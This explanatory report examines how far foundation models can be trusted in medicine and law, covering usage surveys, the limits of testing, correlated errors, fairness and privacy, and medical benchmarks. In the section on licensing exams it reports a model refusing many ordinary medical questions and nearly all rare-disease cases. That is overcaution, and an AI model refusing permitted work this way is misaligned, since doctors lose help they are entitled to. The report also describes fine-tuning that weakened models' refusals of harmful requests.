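# Foundation models in medicine and law: reliability, fairness, privacy and how they are assured

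## What are foundation models, and what would make one trustworthy in medicine or law?

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data at large scale, that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Doctors and lawyers use them directly, by typing questions into a chatbot. They also use them inside products made for their professions, such as a program that drafts a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient, or a research tool that answers a legal question with a list of cases. An error in that work can harm someone's health or make them lose their liberty or a lot of money, so it matters whether people have good reason to rely on these models.

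Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a work by more than a hundred people that grew out of an informal group at Stanford University. They rejected "language model" because some of these models also handle images and other data, and "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that the models are unfinished. Like a foundation, such a model is not much use until somebody builds on it. The word also suggests solidity, which they were careful not to promise, writing that "we cannot characterize whether the foundation is trustworthy or not."

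Building a foundation model starts with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, hides pieces of it, and has the model predict what is missing. BERT, an early Google model, predicted words hidden anywhere in a sentence, while OpenAI's GPT models predict the next word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the right word becomes slightly more likely next time. GPT-3, now an old model, has 175 billion parameters. Because the hidden words are themselves the correct answers, nobody has to label anything by hand, which lets developers train on so much text. Surprisingly, GPT-3 could also do a passable job of many tasks it hadn't been trained to do, given only a description of the task in ordinary language.

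Adaptation fits a foundation model to a particular use. A company can train the model further on a smaller set of specialised examples, such as a few thousand clinic notes (fine-tuning). It can write standing instructions that accompany every question. It can connect the model to a database, so that the model answers from documents fetched for the question and not only from its training (retrieval-augmented generation), or to other tools such as a calculator or a calendar. Most products combine several of these methods and add filters and rules around the model, so a product can be safer than the model inside it. But as Bommasani and colleagues warned, a defect in the foundation model passes down to everything built on it unless someone further along catches it.

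### From the developer to the patient or client

Between the raw data and the person affected there are several stages of work, and a different organisation may be in charge of each.

For the tool that drafts visit notes, a developer first trains the foundation model with no particular clinic in mind. A product maker pays to use the model, adds speech recognition to turn the consultation into text, and writes the instructions for turning that text into a note with the usual headings. A hospital, the deployer, buys the product, connects it to the patient record and decides which departments get it. A doctor then sees a patient with the microphone on, reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The patient chose none of this and may never read the note, but the next doctor will prescribe based on it.

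The case-law research assistant can start from the same model. The product maker is typically a legal publisher or a start-up, and its main addition is a library of judgments for the model to draw on. A lawyer at a subscribing firm might ask whether a tenant can withhold rent over a broken boiler. The assistant returns a few paragraphs with citations, and the lawyer should open the cited cases before writing the advice. The client then acts on that advice, or a judge reads it in a brief.

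No one in either chain sees the whole process, so the finished product is hard to check. Thieme, Nori and colleagues (2023) point out in *Foundation Models in Healthcare* that it is also hard to tell where in the chain a harm arose and how to divide responsibility between whoever trained the model and whoever adapted it.

Many people skip most of the chain. A lawyer who puts a client's problem to ordinary ChatGPT bypasses the product maker and loses any adaptation of the model to legal work. A patient who asks ChatGPT about a lump bypasses both the product maker and the doctor.

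### What doctors and lawyers use them for

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 72% of 1,692 US doctors reported at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey summary's figure of over 80% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% in 2024), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), documenting visits and billing codes (28%) and summarising charts (28%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. The survey asked about AI in general, so some of the uses it counted, especially diagnosis, may run on older single-purpose software. But the growth is in reading and writing tasks, which foundation models do well.

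For lawyers the estimates vary more. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases the figure in its title on just over 700 respondents. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. People who use AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it, so the lower figure may be safer to rely on. Either way, most lawyers now use AI, and in Texas they use it most for legal research.

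Lawyers use general-purpose AI tools more than products built for legal work. Among Texas attorneys who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT and 30% use Thomson Reuters' Westlaw/CoCounsel, the leading legal product. Nationally, nearly 70% of legal professionals use general-purpose tools for work and 42% use legal-specific ones, according to the ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training*.

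Judges, by contrast, lean towards the legal products. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Because more than three quarters of the sample did not respond, the results are a less reliable guide to federal judges as a whole than the random sampling suggests.

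### Trust is not trustworthiness

These numbers show that professionals are willing to rely on the models. They are no evidence that the models deserve it. Philosophers keep the two apart: in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude, "where trustworthiness is a property". Trust can be present without trustworthiness, and the reverse. (Strictly, many philosophers would deny that anyone trusts software at all, since a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray them. Here trustworthiness means only the properties that make relying on a system justified, and that sense survives the objection.)

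Two experiments show that people can trust a model that isn't trustworthy. In the medical one, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site. Four practising physicians graded the answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. The researchers then showed lay people a mixture of high-accuracy AI answers, low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers from the site. Participants could not tell which were which, and guessed correctly only about half the time. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow the low-accuracy ones.

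Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran a similar study of legal advice with 288 people across three experiments. When participants did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on the model's than on the lawyer's. A separate group could tell the two apart better than chance, so an inability to distinguish them does not explain the preference.

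Both results have limits. The studies asked online volunteers what they would do about somebody else's problem. In the medical study, the doctors' answers were short forum posts, some badly typed, and the model was older than those now in use. The legal study did not test whether the advice was right. But neither study provides evidence that lay people can detect a bad answer by reading it.

If people's trust is such a poor guide to trustworthiness, we need to define trustworthiness, starting with what the system is being relied on to do. People usually trust each other with particular things, as they trust a plumber with the boiler. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) apply this to AI. They treat all trust in a model as trust that it will keep to some contract, which they insist must be explicit and tied to a context. For example, somebody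 could test the claim "This tool drafts accurate notes of adult consultations in English, for a doctor to check", whereas "This tool is trustworthy" is too vague to test.

They also give the example of a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time, but whose correct answers cluster among certain kinds of applicant. Someone who knows the pattern can rely on the model for those applicants and ignore it for the rest. On this view, users need a way to tell the good answers from the bad ones more than they need a high average accuracy. If a research assistant is right nineteen times in twenty but nothing indicates which answer is wrong, a lawyer still has to check all twenty.

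### Reliability, fairness, privacy and assurance

Trustworthiness has many parts, and published frameworks carve it up differently. Reliability, fairness and privacy carry most of the weight in medicine and law.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as the ability to perform intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially when conditions differ from those the model trained on. A reliable visit-note tool records the dose the doctor said, even when a toddler is screaming or the patient's daughter is interpreting. A reliable legal research assistant cites cases that exist and support the point, and gives the same answer when a second lawyer words the question differently. Both products fail mainly by hallucinating, which means stating as fact something that is false or that the cited source does not support.

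Fairness is harder to define, since not every difference is unfair. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a matter of unjustified differences in treatment, opportunities, benefits and harms. It adds that neither high overall accuracy nor equal numbers across groups is enough to establish fairness. Thieme and colleagues recount the case of an older medical algorithm that scored patients for referral to long-term care programmes. It gave Black and White patients similar scores even though the Black patients were considerably sicker, so the similar scores hid a difference in need. The algorithm used the cost of past care as a stand-in for health, but less may be spent on Black patients because they have unequal access to care. In law, a chatbot might give vaguer advice to a tenant who asks about an eviction in a second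 language than to one who asks about the same eviction in polished English. That would be unfair to the first tenant, however well the chatbot scores on average.

The same survey defines privacy as protecting people against inappropriate collection, inference, use and disclosure of information about them. If the maker of the visit-note tool keeps recordings of consultations and trains its next model on them without permission, it has breached the patients' privacy even if the recordings never leak. When the American Medical Association asked doctors how AI would affect factors such as efficiency and clinical outcomes, patient privacy was the only factor that more of them expected it to harm than help. Lawyers' duty of confidence is wider in one respect, because it also protects clients that are companies. A lawyer who pastes a company client's merger plans into a consumer chatbot may breach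 that duty, and may also put at risk privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications between lawyer and client from disclosure in court.

Assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system meets stated requirements in a stated use. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued, in a passage quoted in the Research Excellence Framework's *O'Neill 1*, that placing trust intelligently requires some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters". A patient can get some sense of these qualities in a family doctor over the years, but nobody can do so for a language model by chatting to it, so someone has to assess the model on the patient's behalf.

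A hospital might first decide what rate of omissions and invented details would make it stop using the visit-note tool, then have clinicians count both by comparing a few hundred drafts with recordings from its own clinics. A law firm might have its librarians ask the research assistant questions whose answers they already know, and open every case it cites. The evidence has to concern the use in question. Shekar and colleagues mention that GPT-4 beat the pass mark on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points, but that is very little evidence about its notes of a noisy consultation.

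### What makes a setting high-stakes

The stakes of using a model in a hospital or law firm depend on the particular use. They are high when an error causes severe harm, is hard to undo, and falls on a person who often could not have checked the answer. Many uses are not high-stakes. If a model writes a confusing appointment reminder, for example, the recipient can call to ask what it meant.

If a visit note omits a penicillin allergy, the patient may receive the drug before anyone notices the omission. If a model miscalculates a legal deadline, a client can permanently lose a valid claim. The harm also tends to fall on someone other than the user. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case that Schneiders and colleagues describe, a lawyer relied on cases that a model had invented. The court rebuked the lawyer, but the claim at stake belonged to the client, who was suing an airline over an injury.

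Professionals are supposed to catch a model's errors, and in principle they can, since a doctor was in the room and a lawyer can look up the case. But Thieme and colleagues argue that even experts are finding it harder to judge whether an output is correct, because fluent text reads as though it were true. Patients and clients are even less able to tell. One scenario in the legal study concerns someone whose neighbour has failed to get planning permission to replace a house and now seems about to demolish it with a rented digger and call it an accident. The lawyer's advice cites section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, while the model's cites section 196. A planning lawyer could look up both sections in a few minutes, but the person next door has little to go on except how sure each answer sounds.

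## Why are foundation models harder to assure than earlier software?

### Testing a tool that does one thing

Medical software that uses AI is older than ChatGPT, and regulators have a settled way of checking it. A typical example is NeuroICH, which the FDA, the US agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, cleared in November 2024. It looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans of patients with a suspected stroke, and alerts a specialist if it finds any. According to Innolitics, a firm that summarises FDA records, the maker ran the software on 376 past scans and compared its answers with clinicians' readings. Innolitics also reports that, to pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds caught had to be above 80%. This interval is roughly the range of true rates that fit the test result. The software passed by catching 94.8% of the bleeds, with an interval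 from 89.7% to 97.4%.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports a trial of another tool, this time on new patients instead of old scans. The tool works without a doctor to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Researchers enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics and compared the tool's results with those of a specialist reading centre. They had decided beforehand that it must catch at least 85% of diseased patients and clear at least 82.5% of healthy ones. It caught 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it.

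Neither tool is close to perfect. The retinopathy detector missed about one case in eight, but a clinic that buys it knows what it does and roughly how often it fails. The method works because the input is always the same kind of picture, the output is yes or no, experts can label the test pictures, and the maker sells the version it tested.

A foundation model can sometimes go through the same process. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that a tool that uses a foundation model to mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays obtained ordinary FDA clearance in September. This route, called 510(k), requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Because this task is narrow, testers can label the images and count the misses as before. Open-ended work, such as drafting visit notes or answering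 legal questions, is harder to test.

### Where the old method breaks down

Software testers normally start from a specification, which states what the program must do. The car industry also describes the conditions in which an automated car is meant to drive, so that testers can search them systematically for weak spots. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) call an equivalent description of a foundation model's possible inputs "practically impossible". Testers instead use benchmarks, standard sets of questions that let them compare models but aren't designed for a particular hospital or law firm.

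The output is just as hard to specify. Two good doctors would write different notes after the same consultation, and whether an omission matters depends on the patient. SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a statement from a Singapore conference on AI, treats writing specifications for tasks like this as an open problem.

Users can also type anything they like. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper, not official policy, gives the example of a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from laboratory results, vital signs and a free-text description of the patient. A user may enter a combination that nobody encountered during development. The agency adds that when the limits of a product's output are uncertain, it is hard to confirm the bounds of its intended use, which is what the maker says the product is for. Long conversations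 make this problem much worse. If a patient might say any of ten things at each turn, a ten-turn conversation can go ten billion ways, and the model's last answer may depend on everything that came before.

Foundation models can give different answers to the same question because they usually choose each word partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused the same request in 20 runs with different random seeds and settings. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 92.5% of the time, so a tester who ran each request once would misjudge about one in thirteen. Three runs raised the agreement to 95%. The exact figures may not carry over to medical products, because writing a note is a different task from refusing a request and larger models may be more consistent. Testers of those products still have to run each case more than once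 to find out.

The datasets behind foundation models are so large, the FDA says, that developers typically cannot know everything in them, whereas the maker of a retinopathy detector can list the pictures it used. A tester therefore can't easily rule out that a benchmark's questions were in the training text, in which case a high score partly measures memory. It's also hard to tell which rare diseases or areas of law the text barely covered, which are the ones a tester would most like to check.

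### What happens after the test

A product maker might hope to rely on the developer's test results. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, examined what happens to such results when somebody trains the model further. The study fine-tuned three small models, of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters, on medical, legal or financial material. The medical set combined licensing exam questions with questions about research. The study made 216 training runs in total, using clean or deliberately misleading data, four training methods and three random seeds. The models then answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models tend to answer with fluent falsehoods, and responded to 200 harmful requests that they should refuse.

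The results would have been hard to predict. Google's Gemma-2 2B lost 10–13% of its TruthfulQA score after ordinary fine-tuning on medical or financial material, but very little after legal material. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B did slightly better after legal and financial training and slightly worse after medical training. These two models had refused nearly all the harmful requests to begin with. Afterwards they complied a little more often, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The biggest change was in Gemma, which went from complying with 1.5% of the requests to 11.8% after training on clean medical data. (The third model, TinyLlama, had refused nothing in the first place.)

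Paramkusham also tried three ways of preserving the refusals, but none made these two models refuse more. Mixing "safe" dialogues into the training data raised compliance by almost ten points on average, possibly because those dialogues contained mostly helpful answers and few refusals.

In an earlier version of the study, a scoring error made Llama appear to comply with about 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The corrected figure is about 10%. The scoring program recognized "can't" only when it was written with a straight apostrophe, but Llama used a curly one, so the program counted many refusals as compliance.

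These models are much smaller than the leading ones, Paramkusham ran no formal significance tests, and a harmful request is very different from a visit note. Many product makers instead adapt a model through instructions and retrieval, which the study did not examine. Its numbers are therefore poor estimates of how much adaptation degrades a real product, but they do show that the size and even the direction of the change can depend on the model and the subject. Product makers have to test the adapted model itself to know how it behaves.

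The developer may also change the model after a product has been built on it. The FDA points out that products may query models that change rapidly and often, and that are not themselves medical devices. A law firm's research tool might run on one model when the firm tries it out in March and on another in June, with the same name and screen. Developers often let customers stay on a fixed version for a while but eventually withdraw it. The product maker must then test again or rely on evidence about a model it no longer uses.

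### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose a hospital wants to know that its visit-note tool rarely leaves out a drug allergy. It checks *n* notes for patients with drug allergies and finds no omissions. This limits how often the tool is likely to omit an allergy, but doesn't prove that it never does.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

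(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it when no cases of a feared side effect occur in a drug trial.

If 300 notes contain no failures, the failure rate is therefore probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 notes without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful AI output and gets exact figures of 299 and 29,956. If a clinician needs ten minutes to compare a note with its recording, checking 30,000 notes takes 5,000 hours, or almost three years of full-time work. If one note fails, the requirement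 rises to about 47,000 notes.

Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a hospital group that writes a million such notes a year would omit 100 allergies. The bound covers only the mix of patients in the sample. To get the same assurance for patients who speak through an interpreter, the hospitals would have to check another 30,000 of those patients' notes. Each new version of the model requires a new sample. With ten groups of patients and four versions a year, the hospitals would have to check 1.2 million notes annually, which is more than they write.

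Makers of single-purpose tools don't test for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000 either. NeuroICH needed only 376 scans because its test had to show whether it caught most bleeds. But an open-ended tool can fail in many ways, and an average score hides the rare, severe failures. Kaur concludes that test sets of ordinary size give good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. A few hundred notes, for example, are enough to reveal that a tool invents a symptom in one note out of twenty.

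All this assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for language models. Testers often write a modest number of questions and then vary the wording, and a model that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar questions in every benchmark it examined. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation within it. Kaur calculates that with 25 cases per cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The hospital's 30,000 notes would then be about as informative as 8,800 independent ones.

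Real test sets can be much worse than that. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has clusters of about 45 questions with a correlation of about 0.9 within each cluster, so it is equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an evaluation set of 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Similarly, if a tester sends a model a hundred messages and adjusts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts that as one trial.

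The test cases also have to resemble the real ones. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That gap is expected, because the test prompts imitate attacks. But a hospital can create a similar gap by taking all 30,000 of its test notes from quiet offices and then using the tool in a children's ward. Without some reason to think that a model behaves alike on the test cases and the real ones, a test with no failures puts no limit on how often the model will fail in use.

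Finally, a case can be counted as free of failures only if someone would have noticed one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Few hospitals can spare a clinician to look for failures for three years, so they may be tempted to use another AI model instead.

### When different models make the same mistake

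A second model is a good checker only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

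When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other leaderboard they agreed 42% of the time, against 12.7% for guessing. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company and design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

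Models are less reliable at marking each other's answers when they make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models, each one overrated those weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

It also weakens second opinions. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers judged independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of those people were no doubt unsuited to the job, so the gap overstates the harm. Still, a patient who describes the same symptoms to three chatbots may likewise not get three independent opinions.

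The risk is even clearer when products share a single foundation model. The FDA describes how the same model could underlie both a tool that finds tumour tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. A patient who asks the chatbot whether the finding is right may then get an answer affected by the same flaw. Researchers call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture, an idea that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces to work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that legal institutions that share a model could all miss the same extenuating circumstances. An appeal would not help a defendant much if the appeal court's software missed the same circumstances as the trial court's.

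Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, doubt in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the evidence for correlated errors is as strong as it looks. Even unrelated models will tend to fail the same hard questions. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards and allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes a question look hard. OpenAI's models did not seem correlated when they analysed them alone, but the correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. They say they can't yet tell which explanation is right.

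Two models may miss the same drug interaction because the case is hard or because both learned the same error. The reason may not matter to the patient, who is unprotected either way, but it affects the remedy. Using models with more varied training would reduce the errors they share from training, but would do little about questions that are hard for everyone. Before relying on a second model to check the first, a hospital should use cases that people have marked to measure how often the second misses what the first missed.

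### Do fairness, privacy and robustness conflict?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these properties also conflict, so a product maker who fixes one will damage another. They treat each goal as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay the same when something changes. Fairness requires this when a person's sex or ethnic group changes, privacy when one person's record enters or leaves the training data, and robustness when the model moves to a new setting, such as another hospital. But an accurate model uses every pattern that helps it predict, including patterns that these requirements forbid.

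Their worked example is a simulated model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Age affects the prediction through laboratory results, which the researchers count as legitimate, and through the type of insurance, which they count as unfair. A crude fairness rule that made predictions insensitive to age weakened both routes and reduced accuracy. Adding random noise to all the data to protect privacy also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still work out a patient's insurance from the remaining patterns. The model that did best on fairness and privacy used a diagram of cause and effect, which let the researchers remove the unfair routes and keep the medical one.

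This is weaker evidence of conflict than it first appears, because most of the losses were in accuracy and came from blunt methods. In the simulation, fairness and privacy both improved when the model relied less on insurance. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that the two often reinforce each other, and that they chose this single synthetic example to illustrate their point clearly. Their remedy is also hard to transfer to a language model, because nobody can draw a diagram of everything that influences a visit note. They call a full causal specification impractical at that scale.

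Improving one property can still make another worse. Noise added to protect privacy tends to obscure small groups first, because the data contain fewer examples of them, so it can make a model less fair. Testing for fairness can also make privacy harder to protect. To check whether its notes are worse for some ethnic groups, a hospital has to record patients' ethnicity and keep consultations for review, which creates more private data to protect. The right balance depends on the application's purpose, as Mock and colleagues argue, so the developer of a general-purpose model can't set it for everyone. Anyone who changes a product to improve one property should recheck the others.

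### Nobody tests doctors on 30,000 cases either

One objection is that doctors and lawyers don't meet these standards either. They have no complete specification, they meet situations that no examiner foresaw, and they give different answers to the same question on different days. Nobody can fully inspect what they learned from. They qualify by passing exams that cover a small fraction of the work. No hospital has shown that a new doctor overlooks a drug allergy less than once in 10,000 patients, and nobody could enter either profession if entry required 30,000 cases without an error.

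The reply is right that it would be silly to reject a visit-note tool for lacking proof that nobody demands of the doctor who would otherwise write the note. It is better to test whether the doctor makes fewer serious errors with the tool than without it, which takes far fewer cases than ruling out a one-in-10,000 failure.

An exam is better evidence about a person than about a model. Examiners know from long experience which human abilities tend to go together, and a candidate who can explain a difficult drug interaction will almost certainly not invent a patient's symptoms. A language model might do both. New doctors also spend years working under supervision, where colleagues see how they handle cases the exam didn't cover. And a developer's update can effectively replace a model with a different one under the same name, so earlier exam results may no longer apply.

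The other big difference is scale. A doctor's bad habit harms that doctor's own patients, while a flaw in a widely used model can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once. But variety in judgment isn't good in itself, since a defendant gains little from judges who are harsh in different ways. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that algorithms are replacing idiosyncratic human judgment, and casts doubt on the idea that using one algorithm everywhere makes the same people more likely to lose out every time. One model is also easier to correct than ten thousand doctors, provided that somebody notices the flaw.

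Models are far easier to test than doctors. A hospital can run the same 5,000 recorded consultations through a visit-note tool after every update, but no doctor would agree to be tested that way. People still have to check a good share of the results. Even so, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence about a model than about a doctor, because the evidence is so much easier to get.

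## How reliable are the models on medical tasks?

A good medical answer meets the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent clinician would do. It includes everything that matters and suits the patient, for example one whose kidneys may not tolerate the usual drug. It also directs people to hospital in an emergency without sending everyone there, because a chatbot that sent every user to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack but would be useless. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* adds that a model should recognise when it needs more information and explain its uncertainty without sounding too sure.

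A model's answer can harm a patient through an error of commission, where it recommends something dangerous, such as a drug the patient is allergic to, or an error of omission, where it leaves out something the patient needs, such as an urgent blood test. Multiple-choice exams hardly test for omissions, because the right answer is always one of the options.

### Licensing exams

GPT-4's scores on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam were once impressive, but the leading models now score too close together on such exams to be told apart. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that imitate the licensing exam. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered. GPT-5 and two older Claude models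 scored between 94% and 96%.

Part of such a score may come from memorization. As eMarketer points out in *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, developers train the leading models on huge public datasets that include medical exams, a problem researchers call contamination. The multiple-choice format also helps, because a model may pick a rare disease from a list of five when it would never have suggested that disease by itself, and patients don't provide such a list. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, cite earlier work in which models scored well on exam questions about medical images without seeing the images, so the text must often have revealed the answer.

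Models still have room to improve on harder exams. On MedXpertQA, a set of 2,450 questions at the level of specialist board exams, Fable 5 was correct on 66.1% of the questions it answered, and the other three models scored between 50% and 55%.

Fable 5 often refused to answer. It refused 17.4% of the MedQA questions, and most of those weren't hard. Of the 258 questions that it refused or got wrong, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models. On RareBench, which asks for the diagnosis of a rare disease from a list of symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while the other models refused none. A refusal is usually safer than a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't help the doctor who asked, and an accuracy figure that excludes refusals doesn't show the problem.

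The refusals probably came from safeguards against the misuse of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. The refusal rates that Okonkwo and colleagues measured are therefore out of date, but they show how much a safeguard can change a model's usefulness in medicine without changing its knowledge.

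### Conversations marked against a checklist

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test how models respond to health questions asked the way people normally ask them, in their own words. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop its 5,000 conversations. Doctors wrote a checklist, or rubric, for each conversation, and a model marks each reply against it. In a conversation about chest pain, for example, a reply might earn points for telling the user to call an ambulance. The checklists contain 48,000 items in total, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

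OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench and 36.6 on a subset of 1,000 hard conversations. These scores reflect the marks that replies earned, not the share of replies that were right or dangerous. Another subset, Consensus, is closer to a safety test. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as 3,671 examples marked on 34 criteria that several physicians had validated, covering critical behaviours such as referring emergencies. Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 95.5 on it.

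*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the 2025 models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that they were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

Long replies also tend to score better, because they have more chances to satisfy an item on the checklist. A model could avoid omissions by listing everything, but that would be tiresome for a patient and might make the one urgent instruction hard to find. OpenAI now takes marks off replies longer than 2,000 characters and adds marks to shorter ones. On a newer test, HealthBench Professional, this adjustment lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7 and GPT-5.5's from 57.2 to 51.8.

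HealthBench Professional uses conversations that doctors wrote about consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third come from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. The doctors may have scored lower because they did not write down everything that earns points on a checklist, so their score does not show that they practise bad medicine.

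None of these scores measures how real conversations turn out. *Medmarks* notes that a language-model pipeline generated most of the original HealthBench conversations, although doctors had listed the types of situation to cover. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching its noise ceiling for the leading models, the point beyond which differences in score mostly reflect errors in the test. It also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

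### Hospital tasks and clinical notes

Doctors use AI more for summarising and drafting than for diagnosis, so a test of medical conversation covers only part of what they use it for. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a project based mainly at Stanford, evaluated models on a range of medical tasks instead of a single exam. The models available for testing in early 2025 are now several generations old.

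Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* covers newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with a score of 58. Tests of health knowledge make up only 35% of the score, with 25% for accuracy and 10% for not making things up. The rest comes from more general tests of office work, reasoning over long documents and using software tools. The company illustrates the index with realistic jobs, such as turning a doctor's dictation into a structured note, or working out how many millilitres of a medicine to give a child. A high score suggests that a model has the abilities these jobs need, but the index does not measure how often the model would get a dose wrong.

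HealthBench Professional includes writing and documentation, but its overall score doesn't measure how often notes contain errors. To measure that, a hospital still has to check drafts against recordings. A doctor who reads the draft may notice a cough that the patient never mentioned, but a missing allergy is much harder to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to it. An audit in which doctors read only the finished notes will therefore miss many omissions.

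### Harm on real cases

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, NOHARM, from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists electronically. These questions are messier than exam questions, with irrelevant details and missing context. The researchers altered details so that nobody could identify the patients, added information where a case was too unclear to judge, and kept ten cases in each of ten specialties.

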